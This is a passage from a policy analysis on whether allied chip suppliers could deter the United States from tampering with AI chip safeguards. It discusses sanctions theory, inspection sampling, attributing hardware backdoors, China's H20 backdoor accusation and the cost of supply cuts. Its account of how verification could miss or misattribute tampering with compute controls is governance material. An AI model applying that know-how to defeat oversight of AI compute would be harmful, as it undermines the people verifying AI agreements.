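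guywj, who elsewhere describes a coalition of chokepoint holders, gives reasons for doubt in *The Limits of Leverage*. The essay argues from examples and has no data of its own. It puts ASML's sales at about forty EUV machines a year (Dylan's figure is around seventy) to a handful of markets, and notes that the company keeps its lead by working closely with its main customers. Cutting off even one market could damage both its finances and its technology. The essay also observes that Western governments have little practice in directing their leading companies in this way. Dylan's case bears this out: the Dutch government was surprised by how many DUV machines ASML had been selling to China.

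The essay's most general claim is that a chokepoint, like a bee's sting, can be used only once. A customer that has been cut off will look for substitutes or invent alternatives, as China has tried to do under American chip controls. There is some evidence for this from other cases. Drezner judges that China weakened its long-run power to coerce when it withheld rare earths from Japan in a 2010 dispute. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, found that Russian pressure on former Soviet republics worked considerably less well in the 2000s than in the 1990s. They tentatively suggest that Russia's earlier successes had led many of these countries to diversify their trade and energy supplies.

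This is a good argument against using a chokepoint often. It is weaker against a threat reserved for one serious offence, because that threat has to work only once, as long as the target cannot find a substitute quickly. The supplier would suffer the lasting damage by losing future sales and leverage. That raises L and makes the threat harder to believe, but it does not reduce the initial harm to the target.

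### Threats that work without being carried out

Allies may have a record of doing nothing because they were too timid to act, or because their threats worked. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, model bargaining in which the sanctioning state does not know whether its target is weak or tough. A weak target would give in once sanctions began, so it has good reason to give in beforehand. The sanctions that states impose therefore fall disproportionately on tough targets and usually fail, even though the policy of threatening sanctions succeeds.

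In this model, a threat of sanctions can succeed without being carried out. If a weak target would gain 10 by getting away with defiance, and even a short period of sanctions would cost it 50, it is deterred when the chance of sanctions exceeds 10 ÷ (10 + 50), or one in six. But the model includes only states that would rather impose successful sanctions than back down. It leaves out states that would back down against any target, because the target would know this and ignore their threats. Sceptics think America's suppliers would back down in this way, so the model assumes the willingness to impose sanctions that they dispute.

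Morgan and Kobayashi also tested the model's predictions and found no support for them. The data did not show, for example, that threats succeed more often when sanctions would cost the sanctioning state little. They still accept that many threats succeed, but it remains uncertain whether governments reason about each other's costs in the way assumed in the model and in much of the argument about chip suppliers.

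Allies have at least once changed American policy by threatening a penalty. In 2015 the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion in trade sanctions over American country-of-origin labelling rules. The American economy was almost seven times the size of theirs combined. According to Mertens, American officials presented repeal as a way to comply with the ruling and avoid the penalty, and the United States did not retaliate. In his data, the predicted risk of retaliation against a weaker side falls from about 12% to under 2% when an international organisation backs it. Such organisations may choose to back safer cases, though he still finds the effect when he tries to allow for this. However, the stakes in the labelling dispute were tiny compared with a lead in AI, and the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the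 United States has blocked appointments to it.

### If suppliers felt threatened themselves

The sceptical argument assumes that suppliers would have the same interests after tampering as they do while the alliance is healthy. Tampering could change those interests, and V would rise most for a government that found a hidden weakness in the chips running its own ministries and power grid. If V doubles from 10 to 20 in the volunteer's dilemma above while K stays at 8, the chance that at least one supplier acts rises from 26% to 71%.

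Drezner's theory also implies that a supplier that came to expect more conflict with Washington would behave less like an ally and accept greater losses in a dispute. By the same logic, Washington would concede less. That would matter a great deal if the suppliers wanted the safeguards restored, but it matters less for deterrence, which requires only that the United States expect to lose more than it gains from tampering.

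Even if V rose, the suppliers would still need protection, and losing trust in their protector would not give them another one. Taiwan might conclude that the United States had been spying on its ministries and still depend on American weapons.

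## Whether the evidence would be strong enough to act on

Before Taiwan could conclude that the United States had been spying on its ministries, someone would have to find the weakness in the chips, show that it was deliberate and connect it to the US government. To cut off supplies, a government would also need evidence it could show to others, because it would have to justify its losses to its parliament, the firms it ordered to stop selling, and other states whose support it wanted. Most research on verification concerns finding violations, and much less addresses proving who was responsible.

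### What inspectors could find

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one of the six could verify compliance by itself, but that states could probably circumvent the technical ones until research advances considerably. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but how well they would work depends on the loyalty of the people involved.

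For now, confidence depends mainly on physical access. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed to need years of research, though inspectors who can enter data centres, count chips and install cameras could often do without the technology that is still undeveloped. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates such visits as established but invasive. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort.

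Inspectors could not take every chip apart, so they would have to sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand, and imaging the chip in detail to compare it with its design. If *n* devices are compromised and inspectors examine a share *p* of all devices, the chance that at least one compromised device is in the sample is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a thousand devices are compromised and one device in a thousand is examined, the chance of discovery is 63%. This assumes that examiners always recognise the flaw. If they recognised it only half the time, the chance would fall to 39%. Examining one device in a hundred would raise the chance above 99%, at perhaps ten times the cost. Sampling is much less reliable if only a few chips need to be compromised, which may be true for breaking rules on deployment.

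### When the inspector trusts neither designer nor manufacturer

An inspector who trusts the designer but not the factory has to show only that the finished chip matches the design. Research on hardware security often assumes the designer is trustworthy, according to Baker and colleagues, but rival states could not. If the designer is an American company and the United States is the suspect, the design might contain the weakness, and a chip could match it and still be compromised. Inspectors would also have to check the design for hidden functions, which would require the company to show them valuable trade secrets.

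The chip's own reports would not be enough to establish whether it had been tampered with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes hardware tools that can attest to who is running what, and where, in a form other governments can rely on, but only "given trusted hardware". A chip suspected of having been tampered with does not meet that condition.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed protections from design through manufacture and found no single technique sufficient. They recommend several layers of checks, carried out by neutral authorities and strictest for the most critical chips. Ansari argues that the greater danger from states is a supply-chain compromise that affects a whole production run, because altering chips one by one is impractical at scale. He would accept chips that reveal tampering,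 as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than require chips that nobody can tamper with. That standard is sensible for deterrence, which requires detecting tampering but not preventing it.

It may also be possible to avoid relying on a single trusted component. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that compute a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors can later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check it, while optical splitters let the operator confirm that the inspectors have received nothing else. If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it, regardless of traffic volume. This could help catch a state running forbidden work on its own chips, but it would not reveal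 who had planted a weakness in someone else's chips.

To block backdoors, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each build their own version of the chip's security processor, and that the device lock if the two give different results. This design might also help identify a culprit, since a deliberate flaw in a part that only one bloc designed and made would narrow the list of suspects.

### From a fault to an accusation

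A fault that could be accidental is weak evidence of tampering, because accidental faults are common. According to the *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), defective data-centre chips escape factory tests at least ten times as often as the industry's targets allow. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a government initially sees a 5% chance that a state has tampered with chips. Inspectors then find a fault that they would expect to find 63% of the time if the state had tampered and 20% of the time if it had not. The government should now put the chance of tampering at only about 14%. If accidents produced such a fault just 1% of the time, the figure would be about 77%. Inspectors therefore need to know how often untampered chips fail in the same way.

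Proof that someone changed the chip deliberately does not identify who did it. The designer, the factory or the packager might be responsible, or an intelligence service that had infiltrated one of them. If accused, Washington could reply that China had the most to gain from a quarrel between the United States and its suppliers. With only this evidence, a supplier government would have good reason to remove the chips from its ministries, but a weak case for punishing any particular state.

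Tampering is easier to trace to a state when the state runs the chips itself, because the owner is the obvious suspect. Inspectors would need to know who owned the chips, which is one reason Aarne and Petrie want a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Even if inspectors knew the owner, a government could blame a company acting alone. Baker and colleagues would address this by requiring governments to report violations. A host government should notice a violation on its territory before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one would suggest complicity.

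Knowing who owns an exported chip does not show who planted a weakness in it. The best evidence might come from people who took part. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, and another estimated that Europe has at least 200. The community is small enough that inspectors might identify most of its leading members and offer them a safe way to report what they knew. Intelligence agencies might also learn who gave the order, but other governments would struggle to check the agencies' claims, and publishing the proof could expose a source.

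An agreement could reduce the need for such proof by making obstruction itself an offence. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may presume that a state refusing to cooperate has something to hide. A parliament would understand a refused inspection much more easily than a disputed image of a circuit.

### How sure a supplier would need to be

The required standard of proof depends on what the supplier has at stake. In the earlier example, upholding the rule was worth V = 10 to a supplier and acting cost K = 8. Now let c be the supplier's confidence that it has identified the right culprit, and W the additional cost of punishing an innocent state. The supplier acts only if

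**c × V − (1 − c) × W > K**

If W is zero, the supplier must be more than 80% sure. If W is 5, it must be about 87% sure. A government that found a weakness in its own power grid might value the rule at 20, and would then need to be only 52% sure.

Suppliers may have the weakest evidence in the cases where they have the most reason to act. A hidden weakness in exported chips would anger them most, but whoever planted it would be the hardest to identify.

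Suppliers could respond to uncertain evidence in stages. Baker and colleagues list requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive inspections, a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers and, finally, partial penalties. Partial penalties could greatly strengthen deterrence. Suppose a state would gain 10 by tampering and lose 100 in a full supply cut. If inspectors have a 10% chance of tracing the tampering to the state, and suppliers then impose the cut half the time, the expected loss is only 5. Suppose inspectors also have a 20% chance of proving a deliberate change but not who made it, and suppliers then always impose a smaller penalty that causes a loss of 30. This adds 6, bringing the expected loss to 11, just enough to deter the state. However, suppliers would sometimes punish a state that had done nothing.

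Backing from an independent body would help at every stage. It would make the evidence more credible to other governments, and it might also lower K, since Mertens finds that such backing is associated with less retaliation. The neutral authorities that Ilhan and colleagues propose could provide this backing if the accused state did not control them.

### Suppliers as witnesses and suspects

Some of the most useful evidence would be in suppliers' records, which would be more convincing than later recollections because they were made before any dispute. A foundry such as TSMC receives the layout of every chip it makes. Memory makers know how many stacks they have sold, packagers know how many finished processors they have assembled, and both know where they sent them. Suppliers might therefore notice before any inspector did if these figures did not match a state's declarations, or if a chip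 differed from the layout on file. SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association, describes records that track each chip from the raw wafer to the finished device, with digital signatures linking it to its design files.

The same records could incriminate the firm that kept them. If TSMC reported a weakness in an American chip, the US government could respond that the chip came from a Taiwanese factory, and other customers would wonder about their own chips. TSMC would also be accusing some of its most important buyers, perhaps over a flaw that its own engineers had missed or an employee had introduced. A commercial firm in that position has strong reasons to say nothing or to fix the problem quietly.

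Reporting duties would give the firm a reason to speak, because silence would count against it. But a firm that discovered an old weakness might hide it for fear that a late report would look like complicity, so an agreement would probably have to protect firms that came forward promptly. Under the production checks that Aarne and Petrie propose, outsiders could also vouch for an honest factory. Someone other than the manufacturer would test the chips, batches would go to randomly chosen test sites, and representatives of each major bloc would watch the production lines.

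Some chip-producing states would have better access to this evidence than others. ASML and the Japanese chemical companies sell to factories and are less likely to see individual chip designs, so the Dutch and Japanese governments would largely depend on what others told them. The people best placed to see the evidence are in Taiwan and South Korea, which also rely heavily on American military support.

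### China's accusation against the H20

China has already alleged, without publishing technical proof, that an American chip contains a backdoor. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned the chip could be tracked and turned off remotely. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 in China.

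The regulator gave two grounds for suspicion in its statement, which Geopolitechs translated in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include location tracking, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Both grounds concerned what Nvidia might be able or obliged to do, and neither came from testing an H20. The regulator told Nvidia to explain itself and, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), to submit proof. In a statement to the Associated Press carried by CTV News, Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Even Chinese experts spoke conditionally, saying in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) that the risks would deal a huge blow to Nvidia's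 global business "if validated".

The accusation still had consequences. In August 2025, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia asked some of its suppliers to stop work on the chip. But Chinese demand for Nvidia's products continued. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and other documents and identified Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion. Some projects were complete and others only planned, and many relied on Nvidia's more powerful H100 and H200 chips. The buyers included local governments, state-owned companies and universities. In Washington, the proposal for chip tracking remained under consideration, although the Chinese regulator had cited it as grounds for suspicion.

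The case shows that a government can impose costs without public proof when it controls its own market and has other reasons to favour domestic suppliers. The Dutch or South Korean government would be in nearly the opposite position, since it would be giving up sales to a country that protects it. The case also shows that buyers may keep wanting a product they have been told to distrust if nothing as good is available. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* predicts that suspicion of controls built into American chips will create openings for companies in Europe and Israel, but those companies would first need to offer a usable alternative.

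China used the word "backdoor" for something close to the safeguards an agreement would require. Inspectors would therefore need an agreed list of the functions each chip should have, to distinguish declared controls from secret ones. Without it, any government could present a safeguard as evidence of tampering. *The Closing Window* warns that the perceived risk of subversion alone may be enough to undermine mutual verification.

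Penalties that do not depend on proof also deter less. If f is the chance that a state suffers the same supply cut without having tampered, it refrains only when

**(d × a − f) × C > G**

Suppose a state would gain 10 by tampering but would face a 25% chance of a supply cut that loses it 100. If states that don't tamper face no risk of a cut, the expected loss of 25 is well above the gain and deters tampering. If they face a 20% chance of the same cut, tampering adds only 5 to the expected loss, so the state does better by tampering.

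## What a supply cut would cost, how soon, and for how long

So far C, the damage a supply cut would do, has had an invented value of 100, against a gain of 10. Its real value depends on what the supplier withholds and for how long. The further back in the supply chain the supplier is, the later the shortage would reach American data centres.

A chip embargo also differs from an oil embargo, which forces a country to burn its reserves. AI chips last for years, so a country that cannot import them can keep using every chip it has installed. It would lose growth in computing power, which would still be a serious loss because computing power has been growing so quickly.

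### Fabrication and packaging

A shortage would come fastest if Taiwan withheld finished chips. Harithas (2025), in *Wired for Resilience*, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90%. TSMC names each generation of its manufacturing process in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI300 series belong to the 5 nm generation, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*. In the third quarter of 2026, 28% of TSMC's wafer revenue came from the 5 nm generation, 33% from 3 nm and 8% from 2 nm, the newest, according to the earnings call transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*.

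Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors, but far fewer than TSMC. A chip designed for one company's manufacturing process can't be moved directly to another's. Engineers have to rework and test the design, and then the new manufacturer's engineers have to learn to produce it with few defects. These steps usually take well over a year.

Building a new factory takes even longer. According to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*, TSMC had decided by December 2022 to build a second plant in Phoenix. The building is now complete, equipment is arriving, and TSMC expects production to begin in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of its earlier schedule. That is almost five years from decision to first output, even with American subsidies and TSMC's own engineers. An American company trying to replace TSMC during a dispute would have the subsidies but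 would lack TSMC's engineers.

Existing stocks would give little protection. TSMC held inventory equivalent to 82 days of production costs at the end of September 2026, but a Taiwanese refusal to deliver would cover that inventory too. Much of it was probably unfinished wafers, because an advanced chip takes roughly three months to make. American buyers have little reason to keep large reserves, since AI chips lose value as better ones appear.

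According to Harithas, chip users' average inventories fell from forty days' supply before the pandemic to under five in early 2022. Carmakers built eight million fewer vehicles in 2021 because they lacked chips, mostly older, simpler types, at a cost of more than $210 billion. An AI company would be in a better position than a carmaker in one respect, because its data centres could keep running their existing chips, while a car factory needs new chips to finish its cars.

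Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, may be a tighter chokepoint than fabrication. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the supply of processors, limited AI chip output in 2025.

How much a partial cut would hurt depends on which input is scarcest. Suppose factories can make enough processors for 120 finished chips a month, but packaging lines and memory makers can support only 100. Losing a tenth of the processors would leave enough for 108 chips, so output would stay at 100, but losing a tenth of the packaging capacity would reduce it to 90.

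TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the earnings call that the company was mass-producing packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and that he believed no other company could do this. TSMC is developing packages nine and fourteen times that exposure area. Wei was promoting his company's product, and rivals may catch up. Intel has an American alternative for some designs, and its federal grant includes money for advanced packaging in New Mexico. But moving a processor to another company's packaging means redesigning and retesting it.

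### Memory

The United States has its best-known alternative supplier in memory. SK Hynix sold more than half of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and Micron, the American producer, sold roughly a fifth. If South Korea alone refused to sell, Washington could ask Micron to serve American customers first. But Micron makes most of this memory in Taiwan and Japan, so if either joined the cut, the United States would lose some of Micron's supply too.

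Memory reserves are probably small, because buyers can stockpile little of an input that is already limiting production. Memory in transit or waiting at packaging plants might last some weeks, perhaps two or three months. After that, output of finished chips would fall to whatever level Micron and any other willing supplier could support.

Micron could not expand quickly. Its federal grant of $6.2 billion supports a large memory plant in New York and an expansion in Idaho, but Harithas puts the New York investment at about $40 billion over a decade. Chip designers also have to test each maker's memory with their own processors, so approval might take months even for a factory with spare capacity.

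### Machines and materials

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is the most complete in the supply chain, but a ban on new machines would take effect slowly. Factories that already own them could keep printing chips, so the ban would limit only expansion. In autumn 2026, TSMC was still installing equipment at its second Arizona plant, about a year before production was due to start. At that pace, ASML's refusal to deliver a machine today would not affect output for about a year.

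TSMC could soften the effect of a cut by reusing equipment it already has. It is converting 5 nm equipment in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips, and it shifts capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm generations as demand changes. Withholding ASML's most advanced EUV machines, known as High-NA, would be a weaker threat for now, because TSMC does not plan to adopt them until 2030. Intel would have more to lose because it moved to them earlier.

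A refusal to service existing machines would take effect sooner. EUV machines need regular maintenance, and ASML controls many of the parts and much of the expertise. A factory might take parts from some machines to keep others running, so its output would probably decline over months. Pham and Scholten mention reports that ASML and TSMC have developed a switch that can disable advanced lithography machines remotely. Using it in Arizona could stop production there at once. But the reports concern a hostile takeover of the factories, and using the switch in a dispute over tampering would mean disabling equipment that a customer had paid for.

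Replacing ASML would take far longer than replacing a factory. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China, which cannot buy EUV machines, will not have a working one of its own before 2030. The United States would be better placed because some of ASML's crucial parts are American, but it would still need the mirrors and would have to learn to assemble the whole machine.

Other types of equipment are easier to replace. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron to sell machines for coating, etching and measuring wafers. If Japan withheld Tokyo Electron's machines, American factories could use American ones for many steps, though switching would take time.

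Japan's hold on materials is stronger. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO supply most of the world's silicon wafers, according to Harithas. Japanese firms also make nearly all the photoresist, or light-sensitive coating, for EUV printing. They make most of the mask blanks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, and Ajinomoto makes almost all of the insulating film in the bases under large processors. These products are cheap compared with the chips, but production stops without them.

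The European firms Merck KGaA and BASF supply photoresists and other important chemicals, so a Japanese cut would still leave chipmakers with some suppliers. But an advanced factory needs months of trials before it can rely on a new material, and replacing several at once would be harder. Factories typically hold weeks or a few months of supply. They could stockpile more wafers if they expected a dispute, but photoresist deteriorates, so they cannot store enough to last several years.

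The timing estimates below are rough. They assume that the supplier wants to hurt the United States and stops all deliveries that serve American customers.

| What the supplier withholds | Position of the main suppliers | Main alternatives | Before the shortage begins | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | TSMC: about 90% | Samsung, Intel | Weeks | One to two years for a redesign, about five for a new plant |
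| Advanced packaging | TSMC: dominant | Intel for some designs | Weeks | A year or more |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix: over half | Micron | Up to two or three months | Several years for new plants |
| New EUV machines | ASML: 100% | None | About a year | A decade or more |
| EUV parts and servicing | ASML: dominant | Parts from other machines | Months | Years |
| Wafers, photoresist, mask blanks and film | Japanese firms: most or nearly all, depending on the material | European and other firms for some materials | Weeks to a few months | A year or more |

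A supply cut by Taiwan would therefore do damage soonest. South Korea and Japan could do comparable damage after stocks ran out. The Netherlands could cause such damage quickly only by withdrawing servicing.

### How fast the shortfall would grow

The cost of a cut depends on how much computing power the state would otherwise have added. Suppose that its stock of AI computing doubles every T months and all supply then stops. After m months it has the stock it began with, but without the cut it would have had 2^(m/T) times as much. Ignoring chips that fail or retire, the share it has left is

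**2^(−m/T)**

If the stock would otherwise double every 10 months, then six months after the cut the state has 66% of what it would have had, and after twelve months it has 44%. If the stock would double every 7 months, those shares are 55% and 30%.

Recent measurements fall between these two rates. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity was doubling every 7 months. In October, it found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every 9 months. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate, so 9 months is probably the better guide to the near future. A November estimate that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year implies a doubling time of 8.7 months.

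| Months without supply | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| 6 | 55% | 63% | 66% |
| 12 | 30% | 40% | 44% |
| 24 | 9% | 16% | 19% |

These are worldwide rates, and the American stock may grow faster or slower. The penalty also shrinks if growth slows. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Harithas repeats a forecast that the United States will have 160 million leading-edge AI processors by 2030, up from 5.5 million in 2024. At that rate the stock doubles about every 15 months, and a state would still have 57% of its expected number of chips after a year without supply. It would lose a larger share of its expected computing power, because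 newer chips are more powerful.

Computing power may also understate the loss. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than total computing power. If all of that growth came from newer chips, then after a year a state without them would have only 22% of the agent capacity it had expected. The state would lose less if some of the growth came from better software, because it could run that software on its old chips.

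Reserves would push the losses back. With a doubling time of 9 months and reserves equal to three months of normal deliveries, the state would have 79% of its expected stock after six months and 50% after twelve. If a share s of the supply continued, the share left would be

**s + (1 − s) × 2^(−m/T)**

If South Korea stopped selling memory and Micron could meet a fifth of American needs, after a year the United States would have about 52% of the stock it had expected. It would have 40% if supply stopped entirely.

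Withholding new machines would stop the factories from expanding, but they would keep producing. If the output of AI chips stopped growing a year after the ban began, the United States would lose nothing in the first year. It would have 76% of its expected stock after two years and 45% after three. This probably overstates the damage, since TSMC can convert older production lines, and better designs can get more computing power from the same factory.

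### What the installed chips are worth

American companies already hold most of the world's AI chips. Worldwide, these chips had more computing power in January 2026 than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A supply cut alone would not affect any of the chips they already have, though a host government might be able to interfere with those in data centres abroad.

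The head start could last almost two years, or longer. Pham and Scholten put the American share of high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at about 15%, figures they acknowledge are uncertain. If the American stock stopped growing while China's continued to double every 9 months, China would need 2.3 doublings, or about 21 months, to catch up. It is doubtful that China could keep up that pace under American export controls, so the lead might last longer.

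Frontier AI companies would feel a shortage sooner than these national totals suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. If a company planned to quadruple its computing power in a year but could add none, it would end the year with a quarter of what it had planned.

Such a company might still be able to grow. Epoch AI notes that the top AI companies do not use much of the world's AI computing power. They could rent more of it, or the government could direct it to them. If the leading companies used a quarter of the American stock, for example, they could quadruple their use without new chips. Other businesses would have to give up computing power, but a government might accept that to protect a secret lead.

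This delay is the greatest weakness of a supply cut as a deterrent. A government that expected tampering to bring a decisive advantage within six months would give less weight to losses that became severe only in the second year than one that expected a long contest. Financial losses might come sooner, because companies would be paying for buildings and power contracts without the chips to use them, and investors would anticipate the shortfall. But those losses would fall mainly on companies and their shareholders, and a government set on winning the contest might tolerate them.

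### What the supplier would lose

The suppliers that could act fastest sell the most to American customers. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) shows that North America provided 74% of its revenue in the last quarter of 2025 and China 9%. *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62조원대 신기록...AI 반도체 호황 이어져* (서, 2026) reports that the North American share was above 75% by the third quarter of 2026. TSMC generally counts sales by the location of a customer's headquarters, so the North American share includes chips for phones and computers that American companies sell worldwide.

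TSMC's total revenue in that quarter was $46.7 billion, so refusing to supply any North American customers would cost it about $35 billion every three months. It might sell some of the freed capacity elsewhere, but American companies account for most of the demand for advanced AI chips, and American controls limit what TSMC can make for Chinese companies. Refusing to supply only AI chips would cost less, because high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, was 68% of TSMC's revenue, and some of that came from other kinds of chips and from customers outside North America.

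TSMC could survive such a loss for longer than its dependence on American customers suggests. Its operating costs were about $19 billion in the quarter. If it lost three-quarters of its revenue and could not reduce those costs, it would lose about $8 billion a quarter. Investing at the current rate would take another $14 billion a quarter. Its cash and securities, worth about $126 billion, would then last almost six quarters, or about four years if it stopped investing. These estimates leave out taxes, dividends and debts coming due, but also savings on materials. The company would probably have the money to outlast the first year of an embargo, but its shareholders and a Taiwanese government that depends heavily on chip exports might not let it.

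SK Hynix also depends on American customers, who provided more than 60% of its revenue in 2024. That share rose as sales of AI memory grew. The equipment makers look less exposed. The United States provided about a sixth of ASML's sales in 2024, and North America provided roughly a tenth of Tokyo Electron's in the year to March 2025.

Those smaller figures understate what a cut would cost the equipment makers. To affect American chip designers, a cut would also have to cover TSMC and the Korean memory makers, which are among the largest customers of ASML and Tokyo Electron. TSMC alone plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. A cut aimed only at factories on American soil would cost the equipment makers little, but it would do little immediate harm while most American chips still came from Taiwan.

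In the supplier's calculation described earlier, L is largest for Taiwan and South Korea, whose refusal to supply would hurt the United States soonest. The Netherlands and Japan could sacrifice less, but only by choosing a measure that would take longer to hurt the United States or would affect a limited number of plants.

### Whether American factories would end the dependence

The United States has been trying to reduce its dependence for reasons unrelated to tampering. Its share of world chip manufacturing fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 responded with $39 billion in manufacturing grants and a 25% tax credit on investment. Harithas counts about $30.6 billion in awards to nineteen companies by the end of 2024:

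| Company | Award | Main projects |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Up to $7.86 billion | Factories in Ohio, Arizona and Oregon, and packaging in New Mexico |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion | Two factories in Arizona |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | Memory plants in New York and Idaho |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Two factories and a research centre in Texas |

The Trump administration added pressure by using the threat of chip tariffs to obtain investment promises. South Korea agreed in 2025 to invest $350 billion in the United States, some of it in shipbuilding. Under a deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and companies building factories in the United States could import a quota of chips free of the new tariffs. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of moving 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America, which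 Taiwanese officials called impossible.

Industry forecasts are lower than Lutnick's target, but what they predict would still be a large change. In 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group predicted that the United States would have 28% of the world's capacity for advanced processors by 2032, up from almost none in 2022. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond would be in Arizona once it had completed its plans there.

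TSMC's building plans suggest that most of its production will stay in Taiwan for years. Over the next few years, it plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad, so about 70% of the new plants would be in Taiwan. Wei confirmed that TSMC was also considering Texas. High costs are unlikely to stop the expansion abroad, because TSMC expects its foreign factories to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next few years, from about 66%.

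The newest chips still come from Taiwan first, as the Atlantic Council expected in 2023. TSMC began making 2 nm chips in volume there in late 2025. Its second Arizona factory will begin 3 nm production in 2027, nearly five years after Taiwan did. If that gap persists, American factories will be able to replace Taiwan's supply of older AI chips but not of the latest ones. In an embargo, chips one generation behind would still be useful, since the alternative would be no new chips.

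An American factory also needs the rest of the supply chain. In 2025 the first Blackwell wafers from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan withheld packaging, or South Korea withheld memory, those wafers would be of little use until the United States had enough packaging and memory capacity of its own. The United States will probably depend on ASML's machines and most of Japan's specialised materials for much longer, because none of the grants to the four large chipmakers would create another maker of EUV machines.

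Foreign companies may also keep control of the expertise. On the earnings call, Wei described talks about using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. He said different forms of cooperation were possible, but TSMC would have to run the plant. In a dispute, Washington could seize a factory in Texas or Arizona more easily than it could obtain the knowledge of the engineers in Taiwan who develop each new process and help solve its problems.

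Reshoring could reduce the loss from a supply cut. Suppose the American stock of computing power would otherwise double every 9 months, and domestic factories can complete 30% of the chips the country needs, including packaging and memory. Under the formula for a partial cut, a year after foreign supply stopped, the United States would have 58% of the computing power it had expected, compared with 40% if it made no chips.

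That would weaken deterrence without removing it. In the original example, deterrence required more than a 20% chance that suppliers would act. If the loss fell in the same proportion as the missing computing power, from 100 to about 70, that threshold would rise to about 29%. If domestic factories could complete 80% of the chips America needs, the loss would fall to 20, and the expected loss would equal the gain only if suppliers were certain to act.

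Pham and Scholten oppose reproducing the whole chip supply chain inside the United States for a related reason. They argue that a United States able to withstand the loss of Taiwan's factories would be less willing to defend them. China would notice, and the chain of dependence that discourages an invasion would weaken. They accept factories such as TSMC's in Arizona, which spread the risk while leaving other chokepoints in allied countries.

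This distinction is also useful for tampering, though the two risks do not rise and fall exactly together. A factory in Arizona that relies on Dutch servicing and Japanese photoresist leaves the United States open to punishment by those countries, but it reduces the power of Taiwan, whose refusal to supply would otherwise hurt soonest. Taiwan would also become less valuable to the United States, its protector, and might therefore be more cautious about a quarrel. But a supplier that expected less protection whether or not it acted would have less to lose by cutting supply.

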